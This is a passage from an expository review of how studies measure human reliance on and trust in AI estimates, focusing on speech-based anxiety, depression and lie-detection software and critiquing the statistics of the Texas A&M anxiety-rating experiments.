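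The measures also need a lot of recordings. The 0.4 in the example is based on 15 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.64. If an expert's first judgements are seldom wrong, even fewer cases count towards relative AI reliance. Emotion categories exclude more cases, because the rater and the software can disagree and both be wrong. If the rater hears sadness, the software outputs fear and the speaker was neutral, the recording counts towards neither measure.

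All of this depends on the reference standard. For example, a rater might judge that the drama student who sounded calm but felt nervous was "calm", and keep that answer after the software estimates "anxious". The rater has resisted a wrong estimate if the standard is listeners' ratings, but has rejected a correct one if the standard is the student's own report.

### How much a rater could have known

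Counting right and wrong switches treats every wrong switch as a failure, even if nobody could have predicted the error. If software is right in 90% of disagreements and nothing distinguishes the other 10%, a sensible rater follows it every time and is sometimes wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right, but doesn't know the answer.

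They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. The rater in the example has a level of 29 out of 40, or 72.5%. A person over-relies if their level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below. Guo and colleagues then ask how much the person loses by switching too often or too seldom, and how much by switching on the wrong cases. That takes four numbers:

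- $R_0$, the accuracy of the rater alone or the software alone, whichever is better (70)
- $R$, the accuracy of the ideal decision-maker (85, if every case is foreseeable)
- $R_m$, the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who has to switch as often as the rater did (81)
- $B$, the accuracy the rater achieved (71)

The 81 comes from using 25 of the 29 switches where they help and being forced to waste the other four. The two losses, as shares of the possible gain from combining the rater with the software, are

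$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0} = \frac{4}{15} \approx 0.27, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0} = \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.67.$$

The rater therefore loses four right answers by switching too often and ten by failing to tell the cases apart. Telling the rater how accurate the software is overall might correct the number of switches, but to choose better when to switch, the rater needs information about individual recordings, such as a warning that one is noisy.

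The split depends heavily on the 85, which assumes that the available information is always enough to tell who is right. Suppose instead that background noise is the only useful clue. Of the 40 disagreements, 20 involve clean recordings, where the software is right on 18, and 20 involve noisy ones, where it is right on seven. The best policy is to follow the software on clean recordings and keep one's own judgement on noisy ones, which gives 45 + 18 + 13 = 76 right answers. An ideal decision-maker forced to switch 29 times would average about 73. The rater's behaviour is the same as before, but the shortfall is now only five right answers. Slightly more than half of it comes from switching too often, whereas most of it came from poor discrimination when the benchmark was 85.

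Guo and colleagues address this problem by calculating an upper limit that treats every case in the data as foreseeable and a lower one that groups similar cases together. They checked that their conclusions held under both. They reanalysed three published experiments, none of which involved speech. In one, people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did accept the advice too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly, while accepting it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

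In another, which also used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgements. No training or display could therefore have made the team much better than the AI alone. An experiment that pairs strong voice software with novice raters could have the same flaw, so researchers should calculate $R-R_0$ before blaming the raters for a disappointing result.

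### Scores on a scale

Anxiety ratings are usually numbers, and a rater who sees a different number can go part of the way towards it. Suppose the rater first gives a speaker 40 out of 100 for anxiety, the software estimates 70, and the rater settles on 55. A common measure for this is the weight of advice, the change the rater made divided by the change the software's estimate called for:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final}-\text{first}}{\text{estimate}-\text{first}} = \frac{55-40}{70-40} = 0.5.$$

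(Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix.) The measure is unreliable when the rater's first rating is close to the software's estimate. A rater who goes from 69 to 72 after seeing a 70 gets a weight of 3, and if the first rating equals the estimate, the weight is undefined. Researchers have to exclude or cap such cases, and their choice can affect the result.

A weight of 0.5 can mean that a rating became more or less accurate, depending on the reference score. A rater who first gives 40 and then sees an AI estimate of 70 would move to 55. If the reference score is 60, the rater's error falls from 20 points to five. If it is 30, the error rises from ten points to 25. The first rating and the estimate are both wrong in either case, so "switching to the correct answer" has no clear meaning unless the researchers decide how close is close enough.

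When the reference is 60, the rater also does better than either source alone, since the software was off by ten points. Guo and colleagues' method can't account for this because its ideal decision-maker has to pick either the person's answer or the AI's, which they list as a limitation. Schemmer and colleagues also restrict their measures to classification, though they expect that researchers can extend them.

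Choosing a threshold is an easy way to turn every rating into a yes or a no, but the choice can change the result. If "anxious" starts at 50, the rater who moved from 40 to 55 has switched to the software's answer, but if it starts at 60, the same rater has kept their original answer. If the reference score is 60, the rater has rightly accepted correct advice under the first threshold and wrongly rejected it under the second. The chosen threshold may also differ from the rater's own. Guo and colleagues note that in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people's yes-or-no answers did not follow consistently from the probabilities they gave.

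The correlation between the final ratings and the software's measures agreement, so it has the same weakness as the 89%. For ratings, it is more useful to report raters' error before and after they see the software's estimate, separately for recordings where the software was closer to the reference and recordings where the rater's first rating was closer. A rater with good judgement should improve a lot on the first group and get only slightly worse on the second.

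### Asking people and watching them

Questionnaires are much easier to run than any of these methods. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with four statements, including that the AI could provide reliable support and that they trusted it to keep their best interests in mind. Competence and good intentions are different grounds for trust, as *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* explains in its summary of Lee and See's model. An employee might think an employer's mood app is accurate but distrust the employer's reasons for buying it, and averaging the two answers would hide both opinions.

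Answers to such questions predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The questionnaire scores therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared is 0.18).

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, report correlations between 0.80 and 0.95, which seem to contradict this. They asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems, then checked whether participants switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. But the correlations are between each trust level and the average switching rate at that level, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. This is good evidence that people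 switch more when they feel more trust, but it doesn't show that a clinic could predict what a particular counsellor will do from a trust score.

Some of their participants were doctors, who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. At high trust, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. At low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher. Schemmer and colleagues also found that people with more trust were more likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. Whether a rise in average trust after a training course is good or bad therefore depends on how accurate the software is.

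Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't test whether it is, because someone who badly overrates a system will usually believe that their trust in it is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used this kind of self-assessment because the study had no measurements of how well the systems performed, and it acknowledges that a direct test would need them.

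People's reliance on an aid can also follow its accuracy when their reported trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people identify colours with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Reported trust did not differ between the two groups, but people's dependence on the aid followed its reliability. From the questionnaire alone, the researchers would have concluded that nobody had noticed the change. Questionnaires are useful for finding out why people rely on software, but observing people's behaviour is a much better way to find out whether they rely on it.

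### From the experiment to the consultation

Behaviour in an experiment can also be misleading. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers evaluating clinical software depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy. They say that clinicians often use part of a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. In most experiments, the clinician reviews a case and then makes a decision with the help of a prediction, but hospital software may appear as an alert or after the clinician has placed an order. The software's task is also usually a small part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis that seems to mislead a clinician in an experiment might, on a ward, lead to a further test that corrects it. Clinicians also find unplanned uses for the software, such as showing an explanation to a patient.

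This position paper offers reasons and examples but no new experiment. Its objections still apply well to voice software. If a counsellor asks two more questions because of a flag and then concludes that the client is fine, a yes-or-no experiment records that the counsellor rejected the estimate, even though the flag changed the conversation. The doctor who dropped the depression questionnaire after seeing a low-risk score never recorded a first judgement and never switched, so none of the measures above would register what happened.

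Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon reliance measures, and there would be little to replace them with. An experimenter with a reference standard knows which estimates were wrong for every recording, which a clinic seldom finds out. But an experimenter can let clinicians do more than accept or reject an estimate. A study of depression screening could ask doctors before they see the score whether they intend to give the patient a PHQ-9, and then record whether they do so after seeing it. The two measures of Schemmer and colleagues would capture changes in that decision as well as in a diagnosis.

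## The experiments on rating anxiety from speech

The most direct evidence on how people use estimates from speech comes from Texas A&M University, where researchers asked psychology undergraduates to rate how anxious public speakers sounded while software showed the students its own score. *Investigating Trust in Human-Machine Learning Collaboration* (Tutul, Nirjhar and Chaspari, 2021) reported a first analysis, and *Investigating Trust in Human-AI Collaboration for a Speech-Based Data Analytics Task* (Tutul, Nirjhar and Chaspari, 2024) reported a longer one with new measures.

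The two papers almost certainly describe the same eleven raters, so the 2024 results are not an independent replication. In both papers, three of the eleven had experience of behavioural coding (scoring people's behaviour systematically from recordings). The raters' average scores are also the same in both, at 35.72 for agreeableness, 35.36 for conscientiousness and 35 for openness, as are the standard deviations. However, the earlier paper lists 12 students and drops one for inconsistent ratings, while the later one lists 13 and drops two.

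### Eleven raters and 78 speeches

The speakers were students who had ten minutes to prepare a talk from a news article and then spoke for five minutes to a live audience that included professors. Tutul and colleagues used 78 recordings of 55 speakers. One expert in behavioural coding listened to each recording as often as necessary and rated the speaker's anxiety from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). Those ratings were the reference standard for judging both the software and the raters, so an estimate counts as "right" in these papers if it agrees with one listener. The speeches come from the *VerBIO dataset*, which offers other possible standards. It also includes speakers' own reports of their anxiety, and a later version adds moment-to-moment stress ratings from four annotators.

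The software was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$\text{estimate} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{pause duration}) + f_2(\text{loudness}) + f_3(\text{jitter}) + f_4(\text{shimmer}).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the average anxiety rating and each $f$ is a curve that the model learns from the recordings. Training cycles through the features repeatedly, adjusting one curve slightly at a time. Because the score is a sum, the display can show exactly what each feature contributed. For example, a score of 2.7 could be the average of 2.5, plus 0.2 for long pauses and 0.1 for jitter, minus 0.1 for loudness and shimmer together. This breakdown accurately shows how the model calculated the score, but the calculation may still have little to do with anxiety.

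The model's scores correlated only weakly with the expert's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.26, and with only 78 recordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.46. An earlier version with seven features had a correlation of 0.08, and the researchers then dropped the three features that correlated least with the expert's ratings. If they chose which features to drop using all 78 recordings, including those they later tested the model on, then 0.26 overstates the model's accuracy.

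Before starting, each rater had a tutorial with examples of voices high, medium and low in each feature, and a one-to-one meeting with the first author. The raters then used a web page with an audio player, a button that revealed the software's score, a bar chart of what each feature contributed to it, graphs of the four learned curves, and a box for comments. They listened to a speech, looked at the score and the charts, and gave their own rating from 1 to 5. The researchers told them they were free to disagree with the software. They rated 82 recordings, including four repeats to check their attention, in eight batches of about two hours each. After every batch, they answered one question about how far they had trusted the AI in making their decisions, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

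Nobody recorded what raters thought before seeing the score, so the measures of Schemmer and colleagues can't be applied. No group rated the speeches without software, a limitation that Tutul and colleagues acknowledge. In the procedure as both papers describe it, nobody told the raters which estimates had been right.

### Agreement with the expert and with the software

The 2021 analysis includes two rank correlations for each rater, one with the expert and one with the software. The median correlation with the expert was 0.414, which is respectable for students rating a stranger's anxiety. The median with the software was 0.417, and three raters were above 0.5. So the typical rater agreed with the software about as well as with the expert, although the software and the expert hardly agreed with each other.

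That is more agreement than chance would produce. If the rater and the software each picked up some of what the expert heard and otherwise made unrelated mistakes, their expected correlation would be the product of their correlations with the expert, 0.41 × 0.26, or about 0.11. The observed correlation is nearly four times as large.

Reliance on the software could explain the difference. For example, a rater's unaided ratings might have correlated 0.36 with the expert's, and the rater might have given the software's score a little over a third as much weight as their own impression, with both on the same scale. Their final ratings would then correlate 0.41 with the expert's ratings and 0.42 with the software's scores, almost exactly the medians. The software would have helped slightly, and the rater would have used it well, since no other weighting could have raised the correlation with the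 expert above 0.43.

Shared cues could also explain this result without the software influencing the raters. A rater who never looked at the score would produce the same pair of correlations if their errors and the software's had a correlation of about 0.35. This is plausible if both respond to long pauses and the expert sometimes attributed a pause to thinking rather than anxiety. Both calculations are rough because they treat the medians as if they belonged to one person and the rank correlations as ordinary ones. The published figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the truth may well be a mixture that differs from rater to rater.

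A comparison group could have separated them. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, included one in an experiment on guessing people's ages from photographs. Of their 1,058 online participants, those who guessed alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw the software's guess were off by 8.4. Tutul and colleagues (2024) took their distance measure of trust from this experiment but did not include a control group. A second panel of students could serve as one by rating the same 78 speeches without the software, and their agreement with the software would replace the 0.11 with a measured baseline.

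To turn the two correlations into a measure of trust, Tutul and colleagues divided one by the other:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{rater's correlation with the software}}{\text{rater's correlation with the expert}}.$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as good calibration, a higher one as overtrust and a lower one as mistrust. The median ratio was 0.9. Four raters had ratios close to 1, three were below it, three slightly above it and one far above it.

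The idea comes from *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019), which compared two rates: how much information per second people's answers gave about the software's outputs, and how much they gave about the true labels. Participants sorted books into categories and judged whether film reviews were positive. The models were about as accurate as people or better, so the software's answer and the true answer were usually the same, and the ratio of the two rates would be near 1 for someone who used the software sensibly.

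With software as weak as the anxiety model, a ratio of 1 no longer has that meaning. If the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, a rater who ignores the software gets a ratio of 0.26 however well they judge anxiety, because their correlation with the software is always 0.26 times their correlation with the expert. The imagined rater with an unaided correlation of 0.36 would do best by relying on the software more than before. Their correlation would then be 0.43 with the expert and 0.61 with the software, a ratio of 1.4, which would count as overtrust on the 2021 scale. The rater whose ratio was far above 1 may have followed the software too closely, since copying every score would give a ratio of 3.8. For the others, we can't tell from the ratio whether they used the software well.

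### Openness, pauses and loudness

Tutul and colleagues tried to explain why the raters differed. They predicted each of the 858 ratings (eleven raters times 78 recordings) from the software's score, a characteristic of the rater and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means that people with more of the characteristic followed the software more closely. For openness to experience, the coefficient was 0.76 (p = 0.006). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and coding experience made no detectable difference to agreement with the software, though agreeable raters and experienced coders agreed more with the expert.

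The openness result is much less certain than its p-value makes it look. The statistical model allowed raters to differ in how high they rated speakers overall, but assumed that equally open raters followed the software equally closely. In practice, people differ in this for many reasons, and with only eleven raters, some trait will often match those differences by chance. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 participants and no real effect. Models with the same simplification found an effect 17% of the time with four observations per person in each condition, and 40% of the time with sixteen, when the intended rate was 5%. The anxiety experiment had fewer people and many more ratings from each, and the researchers tested four characteristics against both the software and the expert. The 2024 model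 of trust leaves out openness.

A similar analysis found that raters agreed with the software more when its estimate depended heavily on pause duration, and less when it depended heavily on loudness or shimmer. Tutul and colleagues interpret this as people trusting the software more when it uses a feature they consider relevant. The exit interviews support part of that interpretation. Seven of the eleven raters thought a loud recording meant that the microphone was close, which is a good reason to discount an estimate that depends on loudness.

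The interpretation is weaker for pauses, because raters can hear a long silence themselves and may agree with the software before they look at the chart. The researchers did not show different explanations for the same recording, so their results do not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the voice.

### Where raters or the software did better

The 2024 paper sorts the same 858 ratings by the size of the rater's error and the software's error, each measured as the difference from the expert's rating.

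| | Rater did well | Rater did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Software did well | 527 | 221 |
| Software did poorly | 46 | 64 |

The software did well in 748 cases, which is 68 of the 78 recordings, and raters did well in only 573, even though the typical rater had a higher correlation than the software (0.41 against 0.26). This happened because the software rarely gave high or low scores. When Tutul and colleagues grouped recordings by the topic of the raters' comments, the software's average score was between 2.45 and 2.81 in every group, with standard deviations from 0.11 to 0.31. A program that gave every speech a 2.5 would be only half a point off whenever the expert said 2 or 3, but it would be useless for finding the more anxious of two speakers. A rater who uses the whole scale risks larger errors even when they put the speakers in a better order.

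The boundary between "well" and "poorly" is also different for raters and for the software, because each boundary is halfway between that group's smallest and largest error. An error that counts as poor for the software could therefore count as good for a rater.

If one still takes the counts at face value, they suggest undertrust. In 221 cases, the rater did poorly despite seeing a good estimate. A bad estimate could have caused a poor rating in at most 64 cases, and some of those raters would have rated poorly without it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that raters mostly overtrusted the software.

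The researchers coded 204 of the raters' comments by the cue they mentioned, to find out what the raters and the software were each good at. Six cues were associated with a statistically significant difference between the raters' scores and the software's.

| Cue in the comment | Comments | Raters' average | Software's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttering or stumbling | 44 | 3.04 | 2.52 | 2.86 |
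| Loudness or emphasis | 9 | 1.51 | 2.49 | 1.77 |
| Natural pauses | 6 | 1.95 | 2.51 | 2.17 |
| General impression | 86 | 2.10 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Speaking rate | 20 | 2.84 | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Accent or way of talking | 15 | 2.16 | 2.70 | 2.80 |

Raters came closer to the expert on stuttering, emphasis and natural pauses, and the model came closer on the other three. Some of this is expected, because the model had no measure of stuttering and averaged loudness and pause length across a speech. Those averages don't show when a speaker raised their voice to make a point, or whether a pause was dramatic or panicked.

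The software's strengths are less convincing. It had no measure of speaking rate or accent, and its average barely changes from row to row, so it comes closer to the expert wherever the expert's average is near 2.5 or a little above. The significance tests compare the raters' scores with the software's, but don't test which was closer to the expert's. Averages can also match when individual scores are wrong in opposite directions. The results for two of the cues on which people did better are based on just nine and six comments.

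The accent row of the table most needs another reference standard. One rater lowered a score because the speaker's pauses might have come from searching for words in a second language rather than from stress. The expert apparently made less allowance for this, and the paper counts the raters' lower scores as errors. The speaker's own report of anxiety might have been closer to the rater's score. A clinician who learned from this table to defer to software on speakers with an accent would be adopting one expert's way of scoring them.

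### Overtrust measured by reciprocals

The claim that raters mostly overtrusted the software depends on a different measure. For each recording, Tutul and colleagues define

$$\text{trust} = \frac{1}{|\text{rating} - \text{estimate}|}, \qquad \text{capacity} = \frac{1}{|\text{estimate} - \text{expert's rating}|}.$$

A rater overtrusts the software on a recording when trust is higher than capacity, which means that the rater's answer is closer to the software's than the software's is to the expert's. If trust is lower than capacity, the rater undertrusts it. Averaged over raters, the size of the overtrust was 4.12 and the size of the undertrust was 1.59, a statistically significant difference.

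The measure correctly counts any rater who always matches the expert as calibrated, but it also counts some raters who are wrong as calibrated. Suppose the software estimates 2.5 and the expert's rating is 3, so that capacity is 1/0.5 = 2.

| Rater's answer | Error against the expert | Trust | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Perfectly calibrated |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Perfectly calibrated |
| 2.6 | 0.4 | 10 | Strong overtrust |
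| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | Undertrust |

The rater who answers 2 has moved away from the software's estimate in the wrong direction, but gets the same verdict as the rater who was exactly right. The rater who answers 2.6 gets a worse verdict than either, despite being much closer to the expert's rating than the rater who answers 2.

The reciprocal of a difference also becomes very large when the two numbers are nearly equal. If the software shows 2.51 and the rater answers 2.5, trust is 100. If a rater has 40 recordings on the overtrust side, and the gap is 1.7 on 39 of them and 98 on the last, the average gap is 4.1, about the figure in the paper. That rater might never have looked at the software, and might have answered 2.5 because they couldn't decide between 2 and 3. The differences between raters' repeated ratings show that some raters did use fractions.

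Trust can't fall below zero, so the undertrust gap can't exceed the software's capacity, whereas the overtrust gap has no upper limit. The capacity was usually about 2, because the expert's ratings were whole numbers and the software's scores clustered around 2.5, which usually put the software about half a point off. Raters with no particular leaning might therefore still average 4.12 for overtrust and 1.59 for undertrust. The difference was significant across the eleven raters, but a lopsided measure would skew nearly all of their results in the same direction.

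A more basic problem with measuring distance from the software's scores is that the scores hardly vary. Their standard deviation in every comment group was smaller than 0.34 points, the average difference between a rater's two ratings of the same recording. Distance from the software's scores is therefore mostly distance from the middle of the scale. A cautious student who rates nearly everyone 2 or 3 seems to trust the software more than a student who uses the full range, even if neither looked at its estimates.

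One result does suggest that the measure captures something about trust. Across the 88 batches (eight from each of eleven raters), raters reported more trust when their ratings had been closer to the software's (p = 0.002). They may have followed the software because they trusted it, or they may have reported more trust because they noticed that it kept agreeing with them. The rest of the 2024 analysis treats reported trust and agreement as interchangeable, which this correlation does not justify. The group has since looked for signs of trust calibration in brain activity, in Tutul, Chaspari and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception*.

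### Trust over time and after errors

Raters agreed with the software more as the task went on (p = 0.009 for the effect of time in the 2024 analysis). One rater wrote that they relied "heavily on the opinion of the AI model" when unsure, and that they trusted it much more than at the start. This comment is better evidence of reliance than most of the statistics, because it describes a rater using the software's estimate in place of a judgement they did not have.

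In the 2021 figures, four of the eleven raters reported less trust at the end than at the beginning, and the other seven reported the same or more. In the 2024 model of reported trust, which also included personality, time had no significant effect of its own. Some of the raters' growing agreement with the software may also come from tiredness. They listened to up to sixteen hours of student speeches, and may have drifted towards the middle of the scale, where the software's scores were.

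Whatever caused the rise, the raters had not learned how accurate the software was, because nobody told them. Another rater said the software seemed relatively accurate when they reviewed its scores after listening. Without feedback, raters could only check whether the scores matched their own, and scores that stay near 2.5 on a five-point scale are seldom far from a rater's. A clinic is in a similar position if its staff judge a voice tool only from daily use and its scores are never compared with later diagnoses.

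Tutul and colleagues also report that trust fell momentarily after the software made an error. That would be an important finding, since it would mean that people notice mistakes and adjust. Their equation, however, relates trust on a recording to the software's error on *the same* recording:

$$\text{trust}_{i,k} = \beta + a\cdot\text{error}_k + b\cdot k + x_i,$$

where $i$ is the rater, $k$ the position of the recording in the sequence and $x_i$ a constant for each rater. The coefficient $a$ was negative (p = 0.001). Nothing in the equation comes after anything else. To test the claim, the researchers would need the error on recording $k-1$, and raters would need some way of knowing that it was an error.

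A negative coefficient can arise even when trust plays no part. Suppose a speaker is plainly terrified, and the expert and the rater both hear this and rate the anxiety 4, while the software estimates 2.6. The software's error is large, and so is the gap between its estimate and the rater's. In the equation, this counts as low trust when the software is wrong, even though the rater relied only on the speech.

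The researchers also excluded what they call outliers, which were the recordings with the highest and lowest ratios of trust to capacity for each rater, 66 of 902 in all. Since capacity is one divided by the error, this ratio is trust multiplied by error. It is highest when the software was badly wrong and the rater stayed close to its estimate, and lowest when the software was accurate and the rater gave a rating far from it. Both kinds of recording count against the claim that trust falls as error rises, so removing them would push the coefficient in the negative direction even if trust and error were unrelated. They are also the clearest cases of overtrust and undertrust in the data, which readers of the study would most want to know about.

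It is still plausible that raters' scores at least tended to be further from the software's score when that score was further from the expert's, as one would expect if raters were listening and not just copying it. The strength of this tendency is hard to judge without the 66 excluded cases.

Personality adds little to this. In the 2024 analysis, agreeable raters and those generally inclined to trust machines reported more trust, and conscientious raters reported less, but none of the three effects was significant at the 0.05 level. The interactions of these traits with time were significant, with trust falling over the batches among agreeable raters and those inclined to trust machines, and rising among conscientious raters.

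These interactions again come from a model that gives each rater their own average but not their own trend. Barr uses nearly the same case, a comparison of groups over time, as an example of when individual trends are necessary. The model also estimates twelve coefficients with data from eleven people. The earlier paper hints at the opposite pattern for agreeableness. On a scale from 9 to 45, the seven raters whose reported trust held steady or rose averaged 36, and the four whose trust fell averaged 35.25. That difference is trivial, but it is not encouraging that data from the same eleven people can be made to support both patterns. Neither pattern is well enough supported for an employer to use it to choose staff for a screening service.

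### Weak software by current standards

The model in these experiments was modest in 2021, and companies and researchers have since built much better ones. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes a model from Kintsugi. In a test on more than 5,000 speakers who were not in its training data, with the GAD-7 as the reference, its sensitivity and specificity for anxiety were both 70.7%, and its AUC was 0.78. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62 for telling the more anxious half of speakers from the less anxious half.

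The comparison is loose, because the GAD-7 does not measure stage fright. Kintsugi's model also draws on more than tone of voice. When Abramenko and colleagues made synthetic copies of 590 recordings read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, the AUC for depression fell from 0.79 to 0.69, though some of the loss may come from the synthetic voices. Greater accuracy also does not guarantee that an anxiety score measures anxiety in particular. The model's anxiety and depression scores had a correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaires. On a task closer to the Texas one, Boldo and Bombieri (2025) classified student presenters by anxiety level from speech and posture with 75% accuracy (*A Deep Learning-Based Emotion Recognition Pipeline for Public Speaking Anxiety Detection*).

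The better the software, the more weight a rater can give it without trusting it too much. The imagined rater, with an unaided correlation of 0.36, gave the weak model's scores about a third as much weight as their own impression, and this gained them nearly all the accuracy those scores could add. On the same rough assumptions, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. With scores that good, the same rater using the same weighting would reach 0.51 when 0.64 was possible. To reach 0.64, they would have to give the software more than twice as much weight as their own impression.

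## Overtrust: following an estimate that is wrong

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but someone can do that without overtrusting the software. Whether they overtrusted it depends on what they knew at the time.

Suppose a helpline volunteer is right about whether a caller is depressed 60% of the time, and the software is right 80% of the time. A volunteer with no other clue should follow the software whenever the two disagree, even though it will be wrong in about 27% of those cases if their mistakes are unrelated.

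Suppose a client has described weeks of hopelessness and lost sleep, and a counsellor puts the chance of depression at 90%. The software then does not flag the client's speech for depression. If the software is as accurate as Kintsugi's, this result lowers the chance only to 78%. A counsellor who decides from it that the client is fine has overtrusted the software, even though the same result would be a fair reason to stop worrying about a caller who had mentioned no such symptoms.

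People can also overtrust an estimate that is right. A doctor who prescribes antidepressants because of a flag alone has trusted it too much, even if the patient turns out to be depressed. Most flagged primary-care patients are not depressed, and the doctor would treat them for the same reason.

### Acting on a bad estimate, or failing to act

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two errors that result. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

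A psychiatrist would make an error of commission by raising a patient's dose because a voice score suggested a relapse, even though the patient was sleeping well, had gone back to work and had a sore throat. A crisis-line counsellor who normally asks about suicidal thoughts when a caller sounds flat would make an error of omission by skipping the question because the screen showed no flag. Suicidal thoughts would then go undiscussed if the caller didn't bring them up.

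Errors of omission are harder to catch than errors of commission. A false flag usually leads to a questionnaire or a few more questions, which may reveal the mistake. A missing flag prompts no follow-up, so a clinic that questioned only flagged patients would not find the depressed patients its software had missed. Most of the experiments below still concern errors of commission, because the researchers showed an explicit answer for every case.

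### Lies on tape

The anxiety experiments of Tutul and colleagues could not show whether raters overtrusted the software, because the overtrust scores mostly reflected how close a rating was to the middle of the scale. In a later experiment, the same laboratory deliberately varied the software's quality. Tutul, Chaspari and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration for the Detection of Deceptive Speech*, asked 37 students and graduates in the social sciences to decide whether speakers were lying in answer to biographical questions. Each participant read the question, listened to the answer, and looked at the software's verdict and a chart of its reasons before deciding.

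Nineteen participants worked with a better version of the software and 18 with a worse one. Of the 40 recordings, 25 contained lies. The better version caught 16 of the lies and the worse version nine, and each was right about nine of the 15 truthful answers. Overall, the better version was right about 25 recordings and the worse version about 18, fewer than the 20 that would be expected from flipping a coin.

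The researchers detected no difference between the two versions in how much participants trusted them or how often participants agreed with them. This could mean that people followed the worse version as readily as the better one, but agreement rates would have been similar for both versions even if people had ignored the software. Someone who always followed it would agree with either version 100% of the time. Someone who ignored it, and was right as often as the human baseline of 56.75%, would agree with the better version on about 52% of recordings and with the worse on about 49%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the software's. Participants' accuracy would have been far more informative, because people who always followed the software would have been right on 25 recordings with the better version and 18 with the worse. Tutul and colleagues report accuracy for the software but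 not for the participants who used it.

They attribute this result to the two versions being too similar. On the full set of test recordings, the better one was right 58% of the time and the worse one 49%. Nobody told participants which verdicts were correct, so they were unlikely to notice a nine-point difference from 40 recordings.

Reported trust and agreement with the software both fell over the five batches of recordings, the opposite of what one would expect if people grew complacent. The researchers describe the link between trust and agreement as significant, although its p-value was 0.058. As in the anxiety study, participants who were more open agreed with the software slightly more. This was a separate and larger group, but the evidence is still weak because the p-value was 0.048 in a model with fifteen coefficients.

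The same four researchers later used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 50 people doing a similar task. Tutul and colleagues could predict people's reported trust fairly well from these signals, with a rank correlation of 0.63. They were less successful at sorting moments into overtrust, undertrust and well-calibrated trust. Their models reached a macro-F1, which averages performance over the three categories, of 53–55%. Random guessing would score about 33% if the categories were equally common. The models are therefore too inaccurate to use in a headset that warns a rater about overtrust.

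People sometimes reject an AI's accusations. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that participants' final answers were an average of 39.5 points from a less accurate AI's estimate when it was very confident that someone was lying, compared with 22.6 points when it was very confident that someone was telling the truth. With a more accurate AI, the distances were 26.4 and 15.1 points. Extreme estimates leave more room to disagree, but this applies equally to both verdicts. People may be reluctant to call someone a liar. If so, studies of lie detection could understate how readily a rater would accept a milder label such as "anxious".

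### Counsellors who received their own scores

In *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) studied software that assesses the counsellor instead of the client. Ten novice and 11 experienced counsellors recorded a mock session of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The software, CORE-MI, scored each counsellor on empathy, supportiveness and use of the recommended techniques. According to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?*, the software transcribes the session and analyses the transcript, so it depends more on words than on tone of voice.

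Novices seemed willing to accept their scores because they considered the software objective. Experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that didn't match their own view of the session. The paper's title quotes a participant, and the study is easy to read as a demonstration of automation bias.

But these findings are about attitudes that counsellors reported in interviews. The only relevant behaviour occurred in conversation with the researchers, such as when counsellors reflected on their technique while looking at the scores. The researchers did not compare decisions made with and without a score, or insert wrong scores to see who would object. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* summarises a related evaluation in which over 80% of 21 providers said that the software was easy to use and that they intended to adopt it. These answers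 don't show what the providers would do with a wrong score either.

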